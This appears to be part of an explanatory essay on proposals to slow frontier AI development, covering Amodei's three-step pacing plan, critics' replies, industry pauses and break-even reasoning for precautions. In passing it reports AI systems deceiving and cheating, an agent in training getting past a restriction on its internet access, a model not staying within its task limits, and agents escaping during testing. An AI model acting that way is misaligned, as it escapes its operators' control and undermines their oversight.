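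He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study these behaviors directly. He argues that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

How much companies would have to slow down to gain that time depends on how close those levels are:

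**Pace needed = years left ÷ (years left + years gained)**

| Time left at the current pace | Pace needed to gain one year | Pace needed to gain two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 50% | 33% |
| 3 years | 75% | 60% |
| 10 years | 91% | 83% |

If METR is right that Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled, halving it would only return it to the rate before October 2025. The table also assumes that the pace would otherwise stay constant. If it is still rising, companies would have to slow down more.

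A company that slows down alone would soon lose its lead. If Anthropic halved its pace, a competitor four months behind that continued at Anthropic's old pace would catch up in eight months. Amodei's plan therefore has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Some agreements would need government support, because companies can't lawfully make them on their own.
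3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, and the heads of Google DeepMind and xAI supported the proposal. Elon Musk of xAI then added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would prevent some misuse, but companies could still use the unreleased models to speed up their research.

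In August, OpenAI said it had paused one kind of training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August. In September, after an agent in training got past a restriction on its internet access, OpenAI announced a much broader pause covering its most capable models. Reuters reported that it also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within the limits of its tasks in internal tests. Epoch AI has since tested GPT-6.2 Astra, so the hold on new models seems to have been temporary. These pauses show that a company can stop when it sees a specific problem, but not that the industry can agree to slow down.

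On 29 September, Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It doesn't limit the pace of development, so Meta and Nvidia could sign it despite their leaders' doubts about a slowdown.

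### From promises to rules

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) reports that evaluators have begun work inside Anthropic. It also proposes a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and wider limits on the pace of the frontier. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. He also wants companies that comply to still have to pay for harm they cause through carelessness.

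In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz agrees about state laws and liability but doubts that the other rules would be strong enough. He thinks a company could write a risk report that met the law's wording without revealing much. Anthropic already has one safety framework for a California law and a separate policy of its own, and he takes this as a sign that companies will treat legal reports as a formality.

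He also says that companies are not giving evaluators the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect their trade secrets. METR had a similar problem in its separate assessment of Anthropic's research, and wrote in its report, quoted by The Indian Express, that Anthropic had denied a small number of its requests for data. Evaluators can confirm that a company has kept to a speed limit only if they can see the evidence on which the limit depends.

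Amodei still calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are too great to give up, and that developers can make it safe. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei doesn't explain why he expects the company to recognise when to stop. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and Christiano has also called for a pause.

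### The case against slowing down

Trump rejected the September proposal, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. If the first country to build very powerful AI gains a lasting advantage, even a short delay could lose a country that advantage. Alberto thinks the United States can delay without losing its lead because China is too far behind. He also quotes China's Global Times, which called the proposal an attempt to curb China's development. The third step of Amodei's plan would be very difficult while both governments believe that slowing down could make them lose.

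Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, also opposed the call. His company sells the chips that AI developers need, so a slowdown could hurt its sales. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry didn't need to slow down together and noted that Meta had delayed a model over safety concerns, ETV Bharat reported. Companies can deal with some faults by delaying a release, but that doesn't protect the public from agents that escape during training or testing.

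Anthropic called for slower progress while preparing its initial public offering, and some readers took the essay as advertising for the power of its models. Amodei told Fortune (2026) that "warning about risks is not in our commercial interest". But warnings can impress investors as well as frighten them, so neither Amodei nor these readers can prove their case by pointing to Anthropic's motives. If Anthropic limited its own training, that would be better evidence, because it would cost the company money.

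In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should instead concentrate on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. A model can't distinguish a salesperson's request for a persuasive email from a fraudster's, so the recipient's email filter may provide better protection than restrictions on the model. Better computer security and earlier detection of disease outbreaks would also help against both AI and human attackers.

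They also warn that trying to keep powerful AI in the hands of a few approved companies would make society depend on those companies never failing, and would concentrate power, the condition Davidson and colleagues fear. This is a strong argument against rules that protect only the largest developers, but a weaker one against slowing those developers down, because resilience takes time to build. If Amodei is right that a dangerous swarm could be possible within a year, many organisations will not have repaired their computer systems by then.

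### Planning without a date

Most forecasts of very early dates assume no deliberate slowdown, but they could cause one by persuading governments to impose a limit. Forecasts can also speed up development, because investors who expect AGI soon may pay for more datacenters, and governments that expect a rival to build it first may try to go faster. Hindustan Times reports that in January, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind considered a slower pace but said they couldn't adopt one because of geopolitical adversaries.

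A government doesn't need to know the date to decide whether a precaution is worthwhile. If the precaution helps only when AI arrives soon, the chance of early arrival must exceed:

**Break-even probability = cost of the precaution ÷ harm it would prevent**

Suppose a measure costs $1 billion and would prevent $20 billion of harm if AI caused an intelligence explosion before 2029. It is worth adopting if the chance of such an explosion exceeds 5%. Erdil expects full automation only around 2040 but still puts that chance at 20%, which is enough to justify the measure. If the same benefit cost $8 billion, the chance would have to exceed 40%, so the measure would be justified on Kokotajlo's forecast but not on Erdil's. People with very different timelines can therefore agree on cheap precautions while disagreeing about expensive ones, such as a long pause.

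Several measures would also be useful if AI arrived late:

- Independent evaluators and compulsory incident reports would reveal faults in today's models as well as future ones.
- Better security for model weights would make theft harder whichever company or country was ahead.
- Stronger defences against cyberattacks and disease outbreaks would protect people from threats that have nothing to do with AI.
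- Rules against AI that is loyal to one person are easier to pass before any leader has such an AI to defend.
- Regular tests of whether people can withdraw an AI's access and shut it down would show operators where their controls fail.

In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* supported transparency laws and better data on jobs as ways to keep options open, but argued that these were no longer enough. Anthropic also wants governments to have the authority to intervene when a company plans to deploy a dangerous system. That authority would do little harm if it were never used, but a government that waited for a disaster would have to create it during an emergency.

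Mowshowitz thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 might allow or if it fails when nothing decisive happens that year. A permanent ban on new models would be hard to maintain through decades of slow progress, and a safety programme that needs ten years would be useless if a Superhuman AI Researcher arrived next autumn. The ability to slow down is valuable in either case. It would require evaluators with real access, records of how much computing power each company uses, and an agreed way to decide when to stop. Governments and companies can build these before they agree whether to use them.
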